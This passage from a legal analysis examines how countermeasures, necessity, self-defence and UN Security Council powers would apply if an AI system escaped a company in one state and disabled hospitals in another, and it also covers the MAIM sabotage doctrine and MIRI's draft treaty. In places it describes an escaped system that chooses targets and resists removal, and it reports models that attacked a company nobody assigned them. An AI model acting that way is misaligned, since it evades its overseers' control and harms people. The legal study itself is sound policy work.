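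B would be wise to offer compensation to C before it acts, and to A for any harm to people who could not reach an ambulance. "Material loss" would cover those people's medical bills and lost earnings, but might not cover their families' grief. If the emergency lines were down long enough to defeat the plea, the shutdown would be a wrongful act and B would owe full reparation, even if it had offered compensation.

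## Armed force and self-defence

If disabling the servers in A counts as force, B cannot excuse it as a countermeasure, and probably not as necessity. Without A's consent, B would need either authorisation from the UN Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence, and only self-defence would let it act without waiting for a vote.

### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report its actions to the Security Council immediately and end them once the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A victim may ask other states to help defend it, so B's ally D could join in lawful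 self-defence, although D's right to take countermeasures on B's behalf is disputed.

The two articles set different thresholds. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them by their "scale and effects". A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to respond with force. The United States, however, treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, as Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*.

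### When a cyber operation counts as force

The Court has held that Article 2(4) applies whatever weapon is used, so whether an act counts as a use of force depends on its effects. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, sorts these effects roughly as follows.

| Effect of the operation | Is it force? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or physical damage | Yes |
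| Computers stop working or data is lost, with no physical damage | Yes, according to a growing number of states, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack |
| Economic harm, such as a stock market crash | A few states, including Norway, say it can be; Buchan disagrees, because the ban is aimed at violence |
| Software with attack capabilities sits unused in another state's network | No, though it may be an unlawful threat |

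Some scholars read the ban on force as covering any force, even if its effects are very minor, while Buchan would exclude trivial cases and consider the duration, the targets and the damage.

Cutting A's emergency telephone lines for several days would very probably count as a use of force, since people could die. Disconnecting a few rented servers in C probably would not. The hospital outages in B would also count as a use of force if a state had caused them, but on the known facts no state did.

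### Whether the outages are an armed attack

**Scale and effects.** This is the easiest condition for B to meet. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts every reasonably foreseeable effect of a cyber operation, so B could include deaths from delayed surgery as well as damage to computers. If dozens of patients have died, B can plausibly say the outages are as grave as a bombing. Its claim is much weaker if the hospitals have switched to paper records and nobody has died.

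**Intention.** The main authority is *Oil Platforms* (2003). During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and, in a later incident, a mine damaged an American warship. The International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence, mainly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. The Court also remarked that the missile could not have been aimed at that tanker, and that nobody had shown that certain mines were meant for American ships. Many lawyers infer from these remarks that an armed attack must be directed at the victim. An AI system that nobody aimed at the state it harmed would not meet that test.

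Buchan argues against requiring intention under Article 2(4), although most writers do require it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the crews had an outdated map, and China called this a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". This is modest evidence for Buchan's view, since China did not mention Article 2(4). More recent statements by Australia and New Zealand on cyber operations are stronger evidence, because they count the effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected".

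Buchan would therefore ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's act, and whether a reasonable state would have foreseen it. Suppose an intelligence agency sends out software to copy files, and the software teaches itself to delete them. Buchan would hold the state responsible if it released the software without being reasonably confident of how the software would behave. Buchan thought AI was not yet capable of this, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

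This reasoning could make A responsible for an accident involving a military system. It doesn't cover the private company in the invented emergency, whose conduct is not attributable to A. It also doesn't settle the meaning of "armed attack", because a state might breach Article 2(4) by accident without giving the victim a right to use force. That distinction is worth keeping. A state that causes an accident should compensate the victim, but a rule that let the victim respond with missiles could start a war over a software fault.

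States have handled lethal mistakes in this way before. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter jet, and in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting liability. Leys suggests in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that governments may welcome the chance to blame a machine, because it lets them step back from a conflict without looking weak at home.

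Leys also doubts that an autonomous weapon acting without a human command can commit an armed attack. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack but that supplying weapons to rebels is not. Leys reasons that if an autonomous system is a weapon and not a soldier, its victim may have no right of self-defence. The comparison is weak, because the weapons in that case went to people who then decided for themselves how to use them. A state that launches an autonomous weapon is more like one that fires a missile. Leys also overstates the case law on naval mines, since in *Oil Platforms* the Court expressly left open whether mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

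Self-defence is harder to justify against a system that has escaped from a private company. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, many states have accepted that an armed group can commit an armed attack without state involvement. The Court has been more cautious, and in 2004 it described Article 51 as covering an attack by one state on another. But even the wider view depends on a group of people choosing to attack. In the invented emergency, the company attacked nobody, and no state has ever claimed self-defence against software.

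The outages are better seen as an accident than as an armed attack, unless A's government adopts them as its own. B could argue that Article 51 does not say who must commit the attack, and that the system behaves like an attacker because it chooses targets and resists removal. This behaviour would make the danger more urgent, but it would not show that anyone had resorted to force. Governments did not treat the fallout from Chernobyl as an armed attack, although it was dangerous and crossed many borders.

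### States that are unwilling or unable to act

If B persuaded other governments that the outages were an armed attack, but not one by A, it would still have to justify using force on A's territory. The usual justification is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state group may use force against that group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat.

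Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* draws on a survey by the scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks of how states have responded to the doctrine. Many of those responses come from the campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria, which began in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Have used the doctrine expressly | Australia, Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United States |
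| Have relied on similar reasoning | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Used force or joined the campaign with another legal argument, or none | France, Denmark, Norway and others |
| Objected | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela |

Russia is in the first row only because it invoked the doctrine in 2002 over Chechen fighters in Georgia. In 2014 it insisted that action in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the Council's approval. Supporters say that a victim state cannot be expected to absorb attacks just because the host government is weak. Opponents object that the victim decides for itself whether the host has failed, and that nobody checks the decision. The support of about a dozen states, several of them military powers with an interest in the rule, is not enough to establish it as customary law.

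Terranova examines how the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would apply to attacks by armed groups using AI weapons. Almost any government might be unable to stop such an attack from its territory, and the poorest would be least able to, so the doctrine would expose them to foreign force through no fault of their own. Terranova therefore proposes dropping the word "unable". The victim state would first have to offer help, and could use force only if the host state neither dealt with the threat nor accepted enough assistance. If states kept the current test, Terranova would want the victim to show that it was better able than the host to stop the attack.

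In the variant where A is willing but unable, the existing doctrine would favour B. Under Terranova's version, B would have to offer its own engineers, and if A accepted them, B could not use force. This is the better result, since B would get the servers shut down and A would keep control of its territory. But Terranova would still allow B to act alone if B decided that the help A had accepted was not sufficient, which is also a problem with the existing doctrine.

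Both versions also require an armed attack, so A's inability does not by itself give B a right to use force. If the outages are accidental, the doctrine does not apply.

Governments have mostly used the doctrine against weaker states, but the country of origin in an AI emergency may well be a great power. If A were the United States, it would have difficulty denying a rule that it had relied on in Syria. It could more easily argue that the rule applies to terrorists and not to escaped software.

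### Imminence from the *Caroline* to Iran

On day 5 the harm is already happening, so B need not wait for anything. The position is different on day 1, when the system has escaped but no hospital has failed, and different again a year earlier, when the company is still training it. Lawyers use three overlapping terms for force before an attack. Leys, following Deeks, defines them by how close the attack is:

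- Anticipatory self-defence answers an attack that is about to happen.
- Pre-emptive self-defence answers a concrete course of action that the victim expects to become an attack soon.
- Preventive self-defence answers a serious threat when nobody knows when or where an attack might come.

The classic test comes from the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada, then seized and burned an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test and argued that Britain had met it, partly because the American authorities had failed to stop the rebels.

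Roscini reports that several scholars accept anticipatory self-defence on these terms, though others hold that Article 51 permits self-defence only after an attack has begun. Roscini finds no basis for preventive force in the Charter or in general state practice. Three attacks on nuclear programmes have tested that conclusion.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor outside Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radiation over the city. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

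On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and presented the operation as a last chance to stop Iran from building a bomb. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June and told the UN Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. The head of the IAEA had said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Russia, China and many Arab governments condemned the attacks. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, although the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that the American strikes had no legal basis.

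The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger war that killed the country's supreme leader and again damaged nuclear sites. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to attack and Iran would have responded by hitting American forces. By that reasoning, a state could create an imminent threat to itself through its ally's plans. Spain, Russia and China condemned the war, while Canada and Australia supported the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran.

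The Council condemned neither campaign, but the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. The reactions show that more governments now tolerate such attacks than in 1981, or at least hesitate to criticise the United States, but not that states have accepted preventive force as lawful. Israel and Iran had also exchanged missile fire in 2024, so the attackers could claim to be continuing an existing conflict. A state that bombed a foreign AI laboratory in peacetime could not make that argument.

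In an AI emergency, B might be tempted to make the "last chance" argument, saying on day 1 that it could still destroy every copy but that by day 3 the system would have spread too far. If B had firm evidence that the system was about to attack its hospitals, it would meet the imminence requirement under most views that allow anticipatory self-defence. But if a laboratory were only training a powerful model, B could not say when an attack would come, against whom, or whether there would be one. B would have less evidence than there was in the Osirak case, because a reactor's capacity to produce plutonium is much easier to predict than the behaviour of an unfinished model.

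### Limits on self-defence

Even after an armed attack, force must be necessary and proportionate. According to Roscini, force is necessary when there is no reasonable non-forcible means of stopping the attack. The victim need not have tried the alternatives if it could reasonably expect them to fail. In the variant where A is coping, B could hardly show that force was necessary unless the ten-day delay would lead to many deaths and A had refused to speed up.

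Lawyers understand proportionality in two ways. The first compares the damage done by the response with the damage done by the attack. In *Oil Platforms* the Court thought it disproportionate to answer the mining of one ship, which did not sink and lost no crew, with an operation that destroyed two frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The second, which most scholars prefer, limits the victim to the force it needs to stop the attack. Under this test, B could do more damage than it had suffered if nothing less would stop the attack, but it could not use force to punish A or weaken A's AI industry.

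On either reading, B could target the machines running copies, and only while they were a threat. Bombing the company's other laboratories or A's chip factories would go too far. The Court reached a similar conclusion in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, where Uganda had responded to cross-border attacks by seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres away.

Unlike necessity, self-defence does not automatically fail if it seriously harms an essential interest of A. But the law of armed conflict would apply to a physical attack, and it forbids attacks on civilian objects. A commercial data centre is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action. An escaped program does not support any army, so B might have a right to defend itself but still have no lawful target to strike.

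### The threat to sabotage superintelligence projects

Some strategists want states to use force before anyone loses control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI far beyond human ability, because whoever had it could dominate everyone else. Each power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it reached that point. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

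A state would start the sabotage with covert interference and cyberattacks, and could escalate to bombing data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and so improve very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a recursion is a plausible way to lose control of a system, which would endanger even the developer's allies.

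The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that these threats would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes three main criticisms:

- The red line is hard to see. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could cross the line in small steps, and a rival might notice only when it was too late.
- Sabotage mostly causes delay. Developers can go back to a saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.
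- The prize is enormous. A government that believes it could gain permanent dominance, or lose everything to a rival, may accept the risk of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to similar criticisms from several writers. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague red line can still deter, as American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack seem to do. They argue that delay is valuable because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and each escalation would make the next threat more believable.

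The reply about delay is only partly convincing. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret with more money and staff, and a sabotaged AI project might likewise move underground. Nobody has tested any of this on AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the theory into three steps: China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, would therefore attack American projects, and would make the United States back down. The paper gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, so the chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

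The legal case for sabotaging a rival's AI project is weaker than the strategic one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage would be self-defence. Under the UN Charter, self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and building a powerful technology is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair but does little to settle whether sabotage would be lawful. They also stress that, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation. That may make it more practical, but it also puts it outside Article 51, which allows a state to respond to an attack but not to a rival's progress.

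In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A government could therefore lawfully warn that it would defend itself against an armed attack by an AI-equipped rival, but it could not lawfully threaten to bomb a laboratory simply for making progress in AI. A state that will not say what would trigger its strike cannot easily show that the trigger would be an armed attack.

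### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI would rather act earlier, through a treaty that restricts computer chips. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the moratorium into a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than were used to train some models that already existed in 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Groups of more than 16 advanced chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Countries that stayed out might face economic sanctions.

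If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would permit "protective actions" against a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. These include sabotaging its AI projects through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. The actions would have to be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and members would agree not to retaliate if targeted. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence and says that states may have to act early because of the speed of the danger.

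Consent would be the better basis for using force against a member, because a government that joined would have agreed in advance to the destruction of forbidden hardware on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide and other grave crimes. But if the member objected when the aircraft were on their way, other governments might well regard its consent as withdrawn, and lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can authorise force against a state that no longer agrees.

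The draft treaty would give its members no new right to use force against a non-member, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. Its members would also remain bound by the UN Charter, which overrides their other agreements.

| Step | Legal ground it would need |
|---|---|
| Corrupting a rival's training run without physical damage | Usually a countermeasure or necessity, if the intrusion violates sovereignty |
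| Destroying chips by cyberattack, or a data centre by missile | Self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation |
| Threatening to destroy them | The same ground as carrying out the threat |
| Destroying hardware in a state that joined the draft agreement | That state's consent, if still valid, or one of the grounds for force |
| Destroying hardware in a state that did not join | Self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation |

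Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed agreement. If the United States and China ever had that will, they could also ask the Security Council to authorise a strike on a state outside the agreement. That would be a much sounder basis for the strike than a new reading of self-defence.

### Unilateral humanitarian intervention

B might argue instead that it was using force to save lives. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop atrocities in Kosovo, without the Council's authorisation. Britain has since maintained that international law allows such interventions in extreme cases. Few other governments agree, and in 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any such right.

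The doctrine would fit B's case badly even if it were law. Its supporters want to protect people from their own government or from atrocities that government cannot stop, whereas B wants to protect its own patients from an accident abroad. The doctrine might fit better if the system were killing large numbers of people in A and A's government refused all help. B would still have to show that its operation would save more people in A than it endangered, which would be difficult if the operation cut off A's emergency telephone lines.

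### Striking a nuclear-armed state

The law gives a nuclear-armed state no greater protection from lawful self-defence than any other state, but a mistake would have far worse consequences. Delaney's list of possible attacks on AI projects ranges from hacking and cutting cables to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across a continent. The attacked state might not know how far its attacker intended to escalate. Data centres also serve armed forces and power grids, so an attack meant to stop one AI system could look like the start of a general war.

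Hendrycks and Khoja say that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce this danger, and that the race itself creates it. They are right that a race without any communication would be even more dangerous. But an escalation ladder works only if both sides recognise its steps, and in the first days of a loss of control both may be unsure who is attacking whom.

If B's strike were unlawful and grave enough, it would be an armed attack, and A would gain the right of self-defence. Under the American view, A could claim that right even if B's strike was a fairly small use of force. A government that had been slowly removing an escaped program from its data centres could then lawfully strike the network centre or airbase in B used for the attack.

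## What the UN Security Council could authorise

If B attacked servers in A on its own judgement and got the law wrong, A might gain the right to use force in self-defence. Authorisation from the Security Council would largely remove that danger, because a state has no right of self-defence against force that the Council has authorised. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and the General Assembly elects ten more members for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

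### From a finding to the use of force

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Before using them, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Of these three, an accidental loss of control could plausibly qualify only as a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define that term, and the Council may find a threat without finding that anyone broke the law or meant harm.

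| Article | What the Council may then do | In the invented emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Call for provisional measures, which leave the parties' legal claims open | Tell A to preserve its server logs, identify the model and give B a list of the servers |
| 41 | Order measures without armed force, such as cutting trade, transport or communications | Require all states to block the listed servers and make hosting companies search for more copies |
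| 42 | Use military force if Article 41 measures have failed or would be inadequate | Authorise B or a group of states to disable the servers by force |

The Council went through all these steps after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. That day it demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately, and four days later it imposed a trade embargo. On 29 November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. It relied on willing states because it has no army. The Council can skip sanctions if it thinks they would not work, so it could authorise a shutdown on day 6 without waiting for an embargo to fail.

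A remote shutdown could fall under Article 41 or Article 42, depending on whether it counts as force. The Council could avoid that question by citing Chapter VII as a whole, as it often does.

### Why a mandate removes most doubts

A mandate from the Security Council would let B act even if it did not meet the conditions for countermeasures, necessity or self-defence. The mandate could also cover the servers in C and allow B's ally D to carry out the action. A could not object that its AI industry is a domestic matter, because the Charter's protection of domestic matters does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

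Under Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Council's decisions, and this duty overrides their other treaties. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand over two men suspected of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused to issue an interim order protecting Libya, because the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty. If the Council ordered sanctions against A, B would not need an exception in its trade agreements to impose them.

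B might still do more than the Council had authorised. In March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate. Both would probably want a resolution on A to list the machines, set an end date and protect the emergency telephone lines. Even with a mandate, the law of armed conflict would make a missile strike on a civilian data centre hard to justify.

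### Ebola as a threat to the peace

*Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The most useful precedent is Resolution 2177 of 18 September 2014, in which the Council unanimously found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution.

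The Council called on states to lift travel and border restrictions and to send field hospitals, staff and supplies, and it urged them to follow the WHO's recommendations. It did not cite Chapter VII, impose sanctions or authorise anyone to enter the affected countries. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had themselves asked the UN for help.

Resolution 2177 therefore supports B's claim that an emergency without an attacker can threaten the peace, but it does not support a claim that the Council has forced a government to accept help in such an emergency. The Council was also worried that Ebola would cause unrest in countries that had recently been through civil wars. B might not be able to cite similar unrest, but it could argue that a government may mistake the system's attacks for a hostile state's and retaliate, which is a more traditional threat to the peace than an epidemic.

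The Council handled COVID-19 much less well. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt a resolution until 1 July, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the WHO. Even then, the Council described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace. An AI accident in either country could easily cause a similar dispute.

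### Duties for every state

The Council can also use Chapter VII to impose general rules. In early 2004 it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied nuclear technology to several countries through a private smuggling network. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and bound only the states that had joined them. In April the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to:

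- give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws against such people acquiring the weapons;
- control the relevant materials, their borders and their exports.

These duties have no end date and do not depend on any particular dispute. A committee collects reports from states but cannot punish those states. The Council still reviews the committee's work, most recently at a March 2026 briefing described in Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

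A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make companies report an escaped system, to warn other countries about it, and to have the legal power to shut it down. B would then have a clear right to be warned, which it now lacks. But in 2004 some governments, including India's, objected to the Council's 15 members making law for everyone else, and the permanent members could veto any rule that inconvenienced them. The 2004 resolution also dealt with smugglers and terrorists, whom few governments wanted to protect, whereas governments may want to protect AI developers because they are among their countries' most valuable companies.

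### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI and international security. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models had shown a real threat. The Council had discussed AI before, starting in July 2023 under a British presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged to the Council because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise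 easier to obtain. This argument is about misuse, so it gives less support for treating an accidental loss of control as a matter for the Council.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio called the threat one that no member could "contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He also rejected the AI companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying they could if they chose to (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

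The fullest account of their requests is in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted:

- common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are;
- fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents;
- secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats.

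Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions.

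Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw the development of biological weapons by private groups, with or without AI, so Amodei's proposed ban would add most if it placed duties on AI developers. The executives mainly asked for preparation and prevention. None of the accounts of the meeting mentions a request for a finding under Article 39 or for emergency powers over a system that has already escaped.

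Britain and France were receptive. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that preventing disaster could not be left to them (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026). He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Barrot, for France, compared AI to atomic energy and called for international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

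China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Russia said states should decide on controls at the national level, according to Shang and Tan's Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

These statements do not show how states would vote in an emergency. The United States opposed a permanent structure, but it could still support a one-off order against a foreign system that was attacking American hospitals. China supports the UN, but it would probably resist authorising a remote shutdown without the country of origin's consent. At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu opposed using "technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states", as quoted in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

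### When the country of origin has a veto

The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so A may well be a permanent member. It could then veto a finding under Article 39 and any measures that depend on that finding. A permanent member could do the same for an ally. But the veto does not apply to procedural votes, such as putting a matter on the agenda, so with nine votes B could still get a public meeting at which A would face pressure to explain itself.

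Article 27(3) further restricts the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement. Under that chapter the Council can investigate and recommend solutions, but its recommendations do not bind A. The duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII, so A could still veto an order to shut down the servers. If A respected the rule, it could not veto a recommendation that it admit foreign engineers.

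A might well ignore the duty to abstain. Britain observed it in 1947, when it took no part in the vote recommending that the *Corfu Channel* dispute go to the International Court of Justice. Permanent members have since mostly disregarded it, often by describing a dispute as a "situation", to which the duty does not apply. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The final draft did not cite Chapter VII, and Norway said that Russia should have abstained. To make the duty harder to evade, B should make a specific demand before the vote, so that A's refusal or silence shows that there is a dispute.

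### Substitutes for the Council

Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the General Assembly can take up a threat to the peace when a veto has blocked the Security Council. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto the call. In 2022, the Council called such a session two days after a Russian veto. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

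The Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot order them. The 1950 resolution provides for recommending armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and an AI accident would probably be neither. The Assembly may be more useful for organising help that A accepts. After Britain and France blocked the Council during the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. It could set up a technical team for A in the same way.

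Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to alert the Security Council to any matter that may threaten international peace. António Guterres used this power over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. In an AI emergency, the Secretary-General could alert the Council if an affected state's government was too cautious to accuse a powerful neighbour, but would need evidence from that state, the AI company or independent scientists.

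Under Article 53, **regional organisations** need the Council's authorisation for enforcement action, so A could usually veto that as well. West African states sent troops into Liberia in 1990 without authorisation, and the Council commended their efforts two years later. B could not expect such approval afterwards if A had a veto. A regional body could still coordinate lawful sanctions or, as ASEAN did after Cyclone Nargis, persuade a suspicious government to admit helpers.

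### The responsibility to protect

B might also appeal to the responsibility to protect, which UN members endorsed at a summit in 2005. Each state accepted a responsibility to protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Members also said they were prepared to act, case by case, if a state manifestly failed to do so and peaceful means were inadequate, but they would act through the Security Council, so the doctrine does not let B bypass a veto.

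An AI accident is not one of the four crimes covered by the responsibility to protect. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians by people who know of it. If a developer in state A loses control of a program that then disables hospitals in state B, no one is carrying out the attack with that intent or knowledge. The doctrine also concerns A's duty to protect its own population, which does not include the patients in B.

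The international commission that proposed the doctrine in 2001 also wanted it to cover overwhelming natural or environmental disasters. Governments left these out in 2005, so B cannot easily argue that they overlooked accidents. The doctrine might apply if A's officials deliberately turned the system on a minority in A, but the emergency would then no longer be an accident.

### The invented emergency before the Council

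Suppose first that A is neither a permanent member nor allied with one. On day 5, B sends the Council its evidence and asks for an urgent meeting. If A is coping, the Council would probably ask it for daily reports and tell it to deal first with the machines attacking hospitals. Few members would vote to cut A's emergency lines while A's engineers were making progress. If A is overwhelmed, the Council could back a foreign team that A had invited and order C and all other states to search for copies of the AI.

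If A is concealing the source, the Council could give A 24 hours to disclose what it knows and authorise B to disconnect the listed machines if A refuses. The resolution should require B to help move emergency calls to another network before disconnecting the machines, and to withdraw once the copies are gone. If the Council voted on day 7, B could end the attack about a week earlier than under A's schedule. Assessing the evidence might take longer than drafting the resolution because, as the Center on International Cooperation points out, the Council has no regular access to technical experts.

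If A has a veto and uses it, B could ask for an emergency session of the General Assembly. If the debate moved as fast as it did in 2022, B might win a large majority around day 10. The vote would show that many governments believed the danger was real, and they might then judge a plea of necessity by B more favourably. But the vote would not authorise the shutdown or make the loss of A's emergency lines less serious.

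B might get further with a resolution that made no finding about A's conduct. It could order every state to search for copies outside A and require C to disconnect the rented servers. A might let such a resolution pass, since copies abroad could also attack A's own hospitals. The copies in A would keep running until A removed them.

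## How other states might exploit the emergency

A may refuse foreign engineers or veto a Security Council resolution because it has something to hide, or because it fears that other states will use the emergency against it. Opportunistic exploitation means using another state's emergency to gain an advantage that does nothing to end the danger. Engineers from B who copy server logs in A to protect B's hospitals are not exploiting the emergency, but they would be if they also copied the model's weights for B's own AI companies during the same visit.

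| Kind of exploitation | In the invented emergency | Main rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights or secrets | A rival's spies enter the company's network while its security staff are hunting for copies | Sovereignty, and A's own criminal law | No general ban on peacetime spying |
| Using help as a pretext | A rescue team installs hidden access or refuses to leave | The limits of A's consent | A may be unable to see what the team does |
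| Extracting concessions | A neighbour offers engineers only if A gives up a border claim | Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | Covers force but not economic pressure |
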